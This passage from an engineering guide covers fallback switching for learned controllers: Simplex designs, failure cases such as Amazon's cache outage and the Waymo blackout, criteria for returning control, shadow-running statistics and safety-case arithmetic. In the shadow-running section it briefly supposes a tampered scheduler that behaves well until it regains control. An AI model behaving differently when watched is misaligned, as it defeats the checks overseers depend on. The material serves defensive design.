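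Ferreira and colleagues suggest intermediate measures. The car's software can remove fog from an image, use a backup sensor, or give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it cannot distinguish a car from a truck. But many of these measures still rely on learned models, so they are restricted service rather than a fallback to rules.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fallback an easier task, which is to detect obstacles without trying to identify them. The fallback uses fixed geometry and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 metres, for example, an obstacle 50 metres away would have to be at least 0.7 metres tall. The car must be able to stop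 within the distance at which detection is certain, so the guarantee holds only up to a maximum speed.

In Perception Simplex, an earlier version, the car braked to a full stop whenever this detector found a critical obstacle that the learned system had missed. The detector had no information about lanes, so the car also stopped for obstacles beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the fallback use the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles farther away.

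This makes the fallback depend on the learned component, which safety standards forbid, according to Bansal and colleagues. They argue that the dependence is acceptable only if the borrowed output neither feeds the function that the fallback is guarding nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition because it and obstacle detection do not use each other's results. A stage that prepares images for obstacle detection does not, since a single fault there could make the learned system miss an obstacle and also mislead the fallback.

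The borrowed information still adds risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe plan by itself, a missed obstacle has an 80% chance, and a lane fault has a 50% chance of misleading the fallback. In Bansal and colleagues' model, a double failure would then make the plan unsafe 50% of the time with Perception Simplex, 70% with Synergistic Simplex and 90% with no fallback. They exclude double failures from the guarantees of both designs. But double failures may not be rare, because two outputs of one neural network can share its early layers, and a fault there could corrupt both.

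They tested the designs in a driving simulator by making the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle, with 10 runs for each case.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safety design completed a route, because the car stopped and the run ended. Bansal and colleagues have a second improvement for this case. Before overriding the learned system, the fallback sends it the obstacle's position and has it make a new plan. With this change, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in a different simulator.

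The two improvements have not yet run together in one system. The main tests had clear daylight, working sensors and no other traffic, and the proof assumes obstacles do not move towards the car. The results are good evidence that a fallback can brake less often without losing its guarantee. But when replanning fails, the car still stops, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

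In an article for AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. His main example is an outage from around 2001, after Amazon's website had begun to show delivery speeds for its products. The main database could not keep up with the requests, so each web server kept recent answers in a local cache. If the cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly.

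This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the load locked it up. The whole website went down, whereas without the fallback customers would only have been unable to see delivery speeds. Amazon's warehouses around the world relied on the same database, so they stopped as well.

Gabrielson draws several objections to fallbacks from such cases. A fallback that seldom runs can hide a fault for years, and by then the engineers may have forgotten how the code works. Testing is difficult because the test has to reproduce the crisis as well as the failure. The fallback also changes the system's behaviour at the worst possible time. Finally, he asks why the fallback isn't used all the time if it is more reliable than the normal system.

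The invented utility could repeat Amazon's mistake. Suppose its six pumping stations each fill their own tank and all draw from one reservoir at the treatment works. Each station takes 500 cubic metres an hour, and the works can treat 2,000. The scheduler never runs more than four stations at once. If a network fault put all six on the rule after a morning peak had taken every tank below 40%, they would draw 3,000 cubic metres an hour, 1,000 more than the works can treat. A reservoir holding 6,000 cubic metres would be empty in six hours. Testing the stations one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would be following its rule correctly.

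Gabrielson's last question has a good answer here, however. The rule is more dependable than the scheduler but costs more to run, so it makes sense to use the rule only when something is wrong. His preferred alternatives are also less useful in a pumping station. One is failover, which repeats the work on another copy of the same system. A second copy of the scheduler would have the same flaws from training and would also accept the intruder's 10% target. Another is to report an error and let the caller try again, but a city can't wait for water until the scheduler recovers. His warning about hidden faults still applies fully to the utility.

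### Keeping the fallback in practice

Gabrielson's remedy is to run both systems all the time and treat them as equally valid, for example by choosing between their answers at random. If a fallback is essential, he recommends using it in production as often as possible. A plant can approach this in three ways.

The cheapest test is to run the rule constantly on standby. It calculates a command every few minutes from live readings, but the switch does not pass the command on. Staff will soon notice a crashed program or a dead gauge. Because the commands never reach the pump, this test will not reveal a broken wire between the switch and the pump, or a pump that cannot deliver enough water.

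A drill tests the whole chain, from a practice alarm to flowing water. Frequent drills find hidden faults sooner. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, it stays undiscovered for an average of six months with yearly drills and three and a half days with weekly ones. Staff can also choose the conditions for a drill. For example, they could put all six stations on the rule on a quiet night when the tanks are low, and watch what happens to the reservoir.

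Alternating between the AI and the rules makes the fallback part of normal work. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the rules took over every second day, so each site made about 40 routine handovers to its fallback in three months. Staff learn from these what a normal handover looks like. But using the rules every second day gives up half the savings. Using them one day a week would give up only a seventh, so a scheduler that saves 13% would still save about 11% on average.

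All three methods mostly test the fallback in conditions that staff are willing to risk. Few utilities would hold a drill during a drought, a large fire or a cyberattack, and success on a mild day is weak evidence that the fallback would work in those conditions. Luo and colleagues ran each of their trials in the months between the warm and cool seasons. Engineers can simulate worse conditions, but a simulation includes only the connections they have thought of, and the Amazon team had not thought of all the caches failing together.

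Successful drills are also weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the fallback. An attacker could alter it to work during drills and fail only after a real alarm. The utility therefore has to run the fallback and also compare its program and settings with a protected copy. Amazon's objection is strongest for failures that affect every site at once and for plants that cannot run a realistic drill. It is much weaker for a single pumping station that runs on its fallback rule every Sunday.

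### People as the fallback

When the rules fail too, or when no rules exist, control passes to people. They can cope with situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if there are enough of them and they have the skill and the time.

Automation tends to remove the practice that keeps people skilled. In Google's first system, from 2016, operators checked the AI's recommendations and carried them out themselves. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, so Google let the AI act directly. This saved work, but people who no longer adjust a plant every day have fewer chances to learn how it responds. After ten years with a scheduler, the invented utility might have nobody on the night shift who has ever run the pumps by hand.

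The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden takeover can go, although it involved no machine learning. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's speed sensors while it was cruising over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The two copilots at the controls had received no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in its 2012 final report that the pilots' control inputs then put the aircraft into a stall, from which they did not recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

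The automation on flight 447 handed over control because it could not work safely with false speeds, but this left pilots who were not expecting it to fly a difficult aircraft at night. Operators at a water utility usually have more time. They can use it well if the alarm shows them the tank level, the state of each pump and the last few commands, and if they run the pumps by hand for a shift every few months.

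Even skilled people are a poor fallback if too many machines need them at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But the outage also caused a surge in these requests, and eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's admission that the resulting backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion.

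Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections, others had to swerve around them, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. The cars' usual response to uncertainty could also have contributed. They waited for an answer, which was harmless until the same uncertainty arose at hundreds of junctions at once.

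Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, and that a fleet normally sends 10 a minute, so the staff have four times the capacity they need. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Reducing the number of cars that need to ask for help would be better than hiring more people. Waymo announced a software update to help its cars handle power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

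The order in which staff help the machines also matters. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate problem. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

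The invented utility has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose all six stations lose both the scheduler and their rules, and one night operator needs 40 minutes to drive to each station and start its pumps. The last station's pumps would start four hours after the operator sets out. A tank 62% full might last that long on an ordinary night, but one at 36% might not. The operator should start with the tank that will run out first, and will need a way to read all six levels when the network is down.

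## Deciding the problem is cleared and returning control

While the fallback runs the invented utility's pumps, staff have time to decide what to do about the scheduler. They have to establish both that the tank is back to normal and that whatever set off the alarm is gone. They can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

The tank never left its normal range on the night of the intrusion. If the utility had looked only at the plant, it could have given the pumps back to the scheduler a minute after the reversion, while the intruder was still logged in. Fixing the cause isn't enough either. If staff replace a faulty gauge in ten minutes but the tank is still at 33% after a large fire, the scheduler should wait until the rule has refilled the tank.

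### Why switching theory mostly considers the plant

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original Simplex designs, a controller that caused a reversion stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. Many later designs return control automatically, based on the condition of the plant. Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, and Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) use a rule of thumb for that reason in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. The switch checks every command, so if the learned component is still faulty, its first dangerous command causes another reversion.

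That reasoning holds when the only danger is that the plant will leave its safe limits. It does not cover an intruder who stays within the limits and wears out the pumps, or who uses the extra time to look for a way into the fallback.

Damare and colleagues simulated a small power grid in which a neural network controlled the voltage from solar panels, and they altered the network's inputs slightly to make it choose dangerous commands. The fallback took over in time. But the return rule depends only on the state of the grid and how fast it is changing, so the network could regain control as soon as the voltage settled, even if somebody was still altering the inputs.

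### What clears each cause

The evidence that staff need depends on what went wrong.

| Cause | What clears it | What proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The gauge agrees with an independent measurement over its whole range | The current reading looks plausible |
| Changed conditions | The scheduler does well on data from after the change | It does well on its original test data |
| Corrupted model | Staff reload a copy made before the attack and check it against a protected record | The scheduler's commands look normal |
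| Stolen credentials | Staff close every route the intruder had and account for every change made | The intruder has gone quiet |
| Misuse by an authorised user | The utility puts the misused setting beyond that person's sole control | Nobody has broken in or altered the scheduler |

A gauge has to be checked at several levels because an error may appear at only some of them. If it reads correctly at 70% but 3 points too high at 36%, a comparison on a normal day would miss the error that matters most. A sensor can also have given false readings without being faulty. For example, a drone's gyroscope would pass a test in a quiet room but report false rotation when an attacker plays a sound that makes it resonate. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled machines, describes this attack.

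Waiting may not clear the problem, because changed conditions can be permanent. Bulusu gives the example of a drone that becomes unstable under a new load because nobody has updated its control settings. Laboratory tests often miss such mismatches, which then appear only in the field. If a new housing estate has changed the demand for water, the invented utility should retrain the scheduler on some of the weeks since the change and test it on others. If the cause was a three-day festival, the utility can bring back the same scheduler afterwards, with an instruction to use the rule during the next festival.

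After a theft of credentials, closing the contractor's account is not enough, because the intruder may have created a second account, copied a key or left a session open. The alarm's starting time, 02:00, is when the suspicious commands began, but the intruder may have got in weeks earlier, so staff should search back to the first sign of access.

When an authorised person misuses the system, there is no break-in to repair. The manager who lowered the tank's reserve to save money had a valid account, and the scheduler was working. The utility could require a second person to approve any target below 60%, and enforce this outside the scheduler. The person who decides that the matter is closed should not report to the manager.

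Staff sometimes can't find the cause because, as Bulusu notes, attacks are often precise and intermittent. The utility should then assume the worst cause that fits the evidence, usually misuse, and clear the incident on that basis. If the alarm seems to have been false, staff should look for evidence that confirms this, such as a work order that nobody had entered in the calendar.

A thorough investigation is affordable here because the fallback is cheap. If the rule costs an extra $300 a day in electricity, an investigation of 53 days, the average for attacks at the supercomputing centre described earlier, would add about $16,000 to the bill. A plant that loses $100,000 a day on its fallback cannot wait that long. It might use clean copies to rebuild everything the attacker could have reached, and finish the investigation afterwards.

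### Reloading a compromised controller

Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, describe a system that routinely reloads its controllers. Earlier designs that switched among several controllers usually excluded a compromised one for good, which left fewer to switch between. This system wipes the controller's memory, loads a clean copy of its software from read-only storage, authenticates it and puts it back into rotation. It can also change details such as keys and data locations each time to make the same attack harder to repeat.

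The controllers take turns whether or not anyone has detected an attack. If a reload takes *t* seconds and there are *n* controllers, each turn lasts *t* / (*n* − 1) seconds, so a freshly reloaded controller is always ready for the next turn. With a 60-second reload, turns last 60 seconds with two controllers and 20 seconds with four. Because every turn ends in a reload, the rotation removes attacks that the detector missed. If the detector raises an alarm, the system sends the plant a preset command (zero in the analysis) until the next turn.

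Fu and colleagues derive a condition under which the plant's deviation from normal stays bounded on average. Suppose an attack always takes the same time to succeed, and good control corrects the plant as fast as an attack or a missing command disturbs it. The condition then holds if the attacker needs more than half of each turn to succeed. Adding controllers shortens the turns, which helps until authentication takes up too much of each turn. If authentication took 5 seconds, a turn would have to last more than 10 seconds, so with a 60-second reload the condition would allow at most six controllers.

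A bounded deviation can still be large, so the result would not prove that a tank stays above 20%. The analysis also assumes that the switch and the sensors are secure, and the researchers tested the design only in simulation.

Reloading works only if the stored copy is sound. Fu and colleagues treat an altered copy as an attack that succeeds instantly, and show that the plant can tolerate a limited number of controllers with altered copies. The invented utility has only one scheduler, so reloading a bad copy would bring the whole problem back.

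A copy of a learned component also contains whatever the component had learned when the copy was made. The utility has to choose a copy made before the intruder arrived and accept losing anything the scheduler has learned since. It must also check the data it uses for retraining, because altered records could corrupt the scheduler again.

Fu and colleagues exclude stolen credentials from their study. Reloading would not solve that problem, because the credentials would still work on the fresh copy.

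### Resetting the alarm without restarting the scheduler

Designers of factory machinery treat resetting and restarting as separate steps. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, an emergency stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand at the device that triggered it. The reset must only permit a restart, which requires a separate command. The person who releases a stop button may be unable to see that a colleague is still reaching into the machine, so the separate command gives everyone another chance to check.

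At the invented utility, a reset should only record that staff have dealt with one alarm. The pumps stay on the rule until someone gives a separate command to begin the next stage. This matters most when alarms overlap. Suppose a faulty gauge and the intruder have each caused an alarm. A maintenance engineer replaces the gauge and resets its alarm. If the reset also restarted the scheduler, it would put the intruder back in control of the pumps. The switch should therefore prevent the scheduler from restarting while any alarm is latched.

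Requiring a reset at the pumping station prevents anyone from doing it over the network. One person would need about four hours to reset all six stations. That delay might be intolerable in a factory where production has stopped, but here the fallback rule keeps supplying the city with water.

### What shadow running can prove

Once the cause is gone, the utility can test the scheduler by shadow running, which records its commands without carrying them out. Staff need to define an error beforehand, preferably as any command that, according to a simulation, would take the tank below 36% or break a limit on pump starts. A command that merely differs from the rule's should not count, because the scheduler saves money by departing from the rule.

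Suppose the scheduler makes 300 decisions without an error. If its true error rate were 1% and its decisions were independent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The run therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, *n* decisions without an error show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If the scheduler makes one error, it needs 473 decisions in total to support the same 1% limit.

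At one decision every five minutes, 300 decisions take 25 hours. But the scheduler makes 288 decisions a day, so an error rate just under 1% would still allow nearly three errors a day. To show that errors happen less than once in ten days, the utility would need about 8,600 independent decisions without an error, which would take 30 days.

Neighbouring decisions are not independent either. The tank level and the demand at 03:05 are almost the same as at 03:00, so a scheduler that was right at 03:00 will probably be right again. A common rough correction replaces *n* decisions with

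*n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one result and the next, and the correlation fades steadily with time. If ρ is 0.9, 300 decisions are worth only about 16 independent ones, and a clean run puts the error rate below 17% instead of 1%. The utility would need 5,700 decisions, or about 20 days, to get back to 1%. Even 20 clean days in April would say little about a heatwave in July.

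Shadow running also doesn't test the scheduler from the tank levels its own commands would produce, because the rule keeps the tank between 40% and 80%. A scheduler whose commands would make the tank drift slightly too low every hour might look fine, because the rule keeps correcting the level. The utility can reduce this problem by running a simulated tank alongside the real one, using the city's actual demand and the scheduler's commands. Small mistakes would then add up as they would in service, provided the simulation is accurate.

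After misuse, a clean run provides almost no evidence about whether the misuse will recur. An intruder has little reason to act while the scheduler's commands are not carried out. If somebody has altered the scheduler itself, it could behave well until it regains control. Hiding from the scheduler whether its commands are carried out would make this harder, but the readings would still show that the real tank does not respond to them.

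### When the plant is calm enough

The utility also needs a rule for what condition the tank must be in before the scheduler regains control of the pumps. If the switch reverted to the rules at 36% and returned control at 37%, the scheduler might regain control within minutes and lose it again soon afterwards. Switching back and forth rapidly wears out equipment and can make a plant unstable even when each controller would be stable by itself.

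A *dwell time* prevents this by keeping one controller in charge for a minimum period. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths. Within the region where they allowed the learned controller to drive, the fallback took at most 12.45 seconds to return the robot to its path, so the learned controller had to wait at least that long after each switch to the fallback.

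The researchers tested the design in simulation on a track with sharp corners, running each controller 30 times. They had stopped training one learned controller early to make it unsafe.

| Learned controller | Farthest from path, alone | Farthest from path, with fallback | Average speed, alone | Average speed, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.708 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
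| Training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.936 m | 0.805 m/s | 0.500 m/s |

The fallback kept both controllers within the limit but made the robot about a third slower. Jäger and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the long dwell time. On a gently curving track, the fully trained controller was almost exactly as fast with the fallback as without it. The 0.936-metre result is only partly reassuring because it exceeded the 0.681-metre maximum predicted by the earlier analysis, whose random paths had not included such sharp corners.

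A fixed dwell time has to cover the slowest recovery, so it is too long for most others. The 2026 paper by Jäger and colleagues drops it and measures the recovery directly. It uses *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for switching back than for switching away. Control returns to the learned component when

V(x) ≤ αc.

Here *x* is the robot's current error, which consists of its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. V(*x*) combines the two into a single number that is zero when the robot is exactly on course and grows with the square of the error. The researchers proved that V keeps falling under the fallback wherever V is at most *c*. The factor α, between 0 and 1, adds a margin. If α is 0.8, the errors must shrink to about 89% of their size at the edge of that region, because 0.89 squared is about 0.8.

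Setting α to 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0 had no systematic effect in a detailed simulation. The fallback could recover the robot from well outside the region where V ≤ *c*, so there was already a wide gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning. The margin would matter more in a plant where the two thresholds were close together.

In 4,000 simpler simulated runs, the researchers reversed the learned side's steering for three seconds. The robot stayed within 1 metre of its path every time. The fallback needed 2.3 to 2.8 seconds on average, depending on the set of runs, and never more than 4.45 seconds. This is much shorter than the 12.45 seconds in the earlier paper, but the fallback was also different, so the new return rule does not account for the whole improvement.

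On a real robot, the result depended mostly on how far ahead the switch looked before accepting a command. When it looked 0.05 seconds ahead, the robot strayed as far as 11.44 metres from the path. At 0.5 seconds, the robot broke the 1-metre limit in three of 129 fallback periods, all in runs where the switch could choose between two fallbacks. At 0.75 seconds, it never strayed more than 0.68 metres. In three more runs on an urban course, a neural network trained on human driving stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and no fallback period the researchers counted lasted longer than 1.05 seconds.

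In the method of Phan and colleagues, the switch simulates the learned component controlling the plant from the current state for a set number of steps, and returns control to the component if it predicts no reversion to the fallback. Unlike a dwell time or a threshold, this test depends on what the component would do, so it could catch one that is still making the same mistake. It needs a good model of the plant.

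A small wheeled rover used a simpler rule based on distance. At full speed, the switch reverts to the fallback rules if the rover would come within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control to the AI component only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that the next few steps won't cause another reversion.

The invented utility could combine these rules by requiring three conditions before returning control: the tank is above 60%, at least a day has passed since the reversion, and a simulation of the next day predicts no new reversion. All three would have been easy to meet with the intruder still logged in, so they can't replace the checks on the cause.

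### Retraining during the fallback

When the learned component's own mistakes caused the reversion, further training can correct them while the fallback is in control. In the Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues, the learned component continues to propose commands while the fallback runs the plant. A simulation predicts the result of each proposed command. The training program heavily penalizes the component if that result would have triggered a reversion, and otherwise scores its performance.

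The component has to learn from its own bad proposals. Phan and colleagues showed this by training controllers to keep a simulated pendulum upright. During training, they replaced every dangerous command from some controllers with a safe one from the fallback, and penalised the others for dangerous commands. In 1,000 test runs, the controllers trained with replacement produced a dangerous command every time, while those trained with penalties never did.

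They then tried retraining on the rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Reversions occurred in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, and the fallback controlled the rover for about 71,000 steps, each of which updated the neural network. The researchers saved the network at several points and tested each version by itself from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates during fallback | Runs that would have caused a reversion | Runs that reached the target |
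|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

Adding 3 million steps to the original training helped less than these 71,000, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had encountered. But after 20,000 updates, more runs timed out and the average performance score was slightly worse than before retraining. A utility that put a partly retrained scheduler back in service could get fewer reversions but worse pumping.

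The second test was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback switches the insulin pump off. The original network produced a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. But the researchers had deliberately undertrained the original, so there was a lot to correct. Both tests were simulations, and the rover's obstacles were in the same places in training and testing.

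Damare and colleagues compared two ways of retraining their grid controller. The first simulated the network's own proposals, as in Neural Simplex. The second used the commands the fallback actually sent and what happened next, plus the penalised mistake that caused the reversion. Both gave similar benefits, but the second needs no simulation.

The hypothetical utility should not retrain the scheduler automatically after every alarm. If a faulty gauge caused the alarm, the scheduler would learn from false readings. If an intruder had altered the demand records, retraining could build those changes into the scheduler. Staff should remove the cause before retraining. Retraining also produces a new scheduler, so the old version's decisions in shadow running no longer count and the 20 days have to start again.

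### Returning in stages

Shadow running cannot show how the plant responds to the scheduler, so the next step is to give it a small amount of real control. The utility might use these stages:

| Stage | What the scheduler controls | What must happen before the next stage | Who approves the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback control | Nothing | Staff remove the cause and reset every alarm | The head of security after misuse, or the maintenance manager after a fault |
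| Shadow running | Nothing | 20 days without a serious error | The operations manager |
| Limited authority | One station, at first for six quiet hours a day | Two weeks without an alarm, including a week of morning peaks | The person responsible for the city's water supply |
| Full authority | All six stations, within the 36% limit | – | – |

One station for six hours a day is about 4% of the utility's pumping time, so a mistake would do little damage. The switch can restrict the scheduler further by taking over whenever the tank falls below 60%. But quiet hours are also the easiest to schedule, so the scheduler should handle the morning peak at one station before it gets the other five.

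The scheduler's engineers and its vendor should supply the evidence, but they shouldn't approve the return by themselves, because they want the system back in service. The manager paying for the extra electricity is also a poor choice of approver. Agreeing on the criteria before an incident makes them harder to relax afterwards. Each approval should name the exact version of the scheduler and its settings, and lapse if either changes.

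A repeat alarm at any stage should automatically switch all six stations back to the rules. It is also more likely to be real than the first alarm was. On ordinary days, only 9% of the invented monitor's alarms are real. Suppose the problem has a one-in-20 chance of coming back each day just after a return. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of real alarms rises to 83%. The scheduler should go back to the first stage, since a repeat suggests that staff missed the cause or that there was a second one.

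Programmers use a similar sequence in a *circuit breaker*, code that stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. The breaker is normally closed, which lets calls through. After too many failures, it opens, blocks calls and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again and restarts the timer.

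Limited authority resembles the half-open state, because both try the suspect part on a little real work and cut it off quickly if it fails. But the utility should not copy the timer. A timer suits an overloaded web service, which often recovers if left alone for a minute and usually loses one request when a trial fails. Waiting does not remove an intruder, and successful trials would prove little, since the intruder could leave the first few commands alone.

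### When return can be automatic

Some machines have to return control automatically. The delivery robot makes 20 control decisions a second and often needs its fallback for only a second or two, so a person could not approve each return. The drones in the SOTER tests and some mobile phones also return control without human approval.

Automatic return is reasonable when the cause of the alarm is temporary and the switch can directly measure that it has passed, as with a low battery or a robot that has drifted off course. The fallback must also be able to rescue the plant if returning control was a mistake. The learned component and its settings should not have changed in the meantime, and there should be no sign of misuse. Automatic return is not reasonable after an alarm from a security monitor, because the switch cannot measure whether an intruder has left.

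The invented utility doesn't need automatic return, since it loses little by spending a few more days on the fallback rule. A machine that does need it should limit how often it happens. If a robot reverts to its fallback five times in ten minutes, something is wrong that the return conditions don't measure, even though the robot met them each time. The switch should then latch, keeping the fallback in control until someone has investigated.

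## The safety argument and its arithmetic

Before the invented utility lets the scheduler control the pumps, somebody has to decide whether the alarm, the switch and the fallback make this safe enough. Engineers set out their reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software have to make one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that this puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the product's risk stays below the regulator's limit.

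### What a safety case contains

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems that contain learned components. Their cases consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support directly, so engineers split it into narrower claims until they can check each one. They must justify every split with a *side claim* about why the narrower claims are enough.

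The invented utility's main claim might be that the tank will stay above 20% while the scheduler is in use. A narrower claim, supported by drill records, is that water reaches the tank within five minutes of the fallback's command. A side claim is that the scheduler can affect the tank only through the pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend making every step deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the narrower ones are. This can require extra evidence, because engineers can no longer leave gaps to the reader's judgement.

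A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim. A failed drill rebuts the claim that the fallback works, because it is evidence that the claim is false. If every successful drill took place on a mild night, that undercuts the claim, because the drills don't show whether the fallback would work in a heatwave.

### Why the argument leaves out the learned component

The usual argument for reversion starts from the difficulty of checking the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that very high confidence in a system requires both testing and an understanding of how its critical parts work inside, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, note that formally verifying a black-box autopilot for many vehicles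 and uses is generally too expensive.

The alternative is to make no safety claim about the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat it as an untrusted black box and guard it from outside. They call this the safe use of AI, as opposed to safe AI. Engineers can then retrain or replace the component without starting the safety case again.

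The safety work moves from the learned component to other parts of the system. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) allows engineers to treat the learned component as unrelated to safety if the monitor is sufficiently independent of it and they have removed the causes that could disable both. But they must then build the monitor to the safety level that the learned component would otherwise have needed.

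For the invented utility, the argument needs these premises:

- An alarm detects every dangerous fault while the plant is still recoverable.
- The scheduler can reach the pumps only through the switch.
- The switch acts on the alarm, and the handover finishes within the time allowed.
- The fallback can keep the plant safe from any condition in which it might take over.
- No single cause makes the scheduler dangerous and also disables its protection.
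- A spurious reversion does little harm.
- The plant and its conditions of use are still the ones that the engineers analysed.

No real alarm or fallback works every time, so the utility also has to estimate how often this protection will fail.

### How many hazards remain

Let a hazard be an event in which the tank falls below 20%. A simple model gives

hazards per year = λ[*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*] + *sr*.

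Here λ is the number of dangerous faults in the scheduler per year, each of which would cause a hazard if nothing intervened. The chance that the alarm misses a fault or comes too late is *m*. If the alarm works, *f* is the chance that the handover or the fallback fails. The utility has *s* spurious reversions a year, and each has a chance *r* of causing a hazard by itself.

All the figures that follow are invented. With λ = 2, *m* = 0.05, *f* = 0.02, *s* = 10 and *r* = 0.001, the result is

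2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) + 10 × 0.001 = 0.148,

or about one hazard every seven years. Without reversion there would be two a year.

Missed and late alarms cause 0.1 of these hazards a year, failures of the handover or fallback cause 0.038, and spurious reversions cause 0.01. The utility should therefore improve the alarm first. Halving *m* would reduce the total to 0.099, while halving *f* would reduce it only to 0.129. A more sensitive alarm would probably cause more spurious reversions, but 49 more a year would be needed to cancel the benefit of halving *m*. If *r* were 0.01 instead of 0.001, about five more would cancel it.

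Some of these numbers are much easier to support with evidence than others. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 0.02, the utility needs 149 drills without a failure, or almost three years of weekly drills. To show that *m* is below 0.05, it needs to stage 59 faults that resemble real ones and detect them all in time. Showing that *r* is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 harmless spurious reversions, or 300 years at ten a year, so engineers can only estimate *r* by analysing what a reversion does to the plant.

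The monitor's ordinary records may not help much either. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of learned components, notes that runtime monitors typically report whether a system has broken a constraint, without quantifying confidence in the probability of failure.

Published tests suggest that 5% is an optimistic value of *m* for a machine that relies on cameras. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One monitor checked that the aircraft was within its planned approach, another checked for pictures unlike the training data, and the third checked for unusual activity inside the network. The network made errors on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic pictures. Together the monitors caught 48% of those pictures,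 but they also rejected correctly read pictures amounting to 31% of the whole set.

If the invented utility's alarm missed 52% of faults, the formula would give 1.07 hazards a year. The comparison is rough, because an aircraft takes many pictures during a landing and a monitor that misses an error in one may catch it in the next. In another test, the second monitor caught every error in strongly blurred pictures, but only because it rejected every picture. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much to be used in safety-critical systems.

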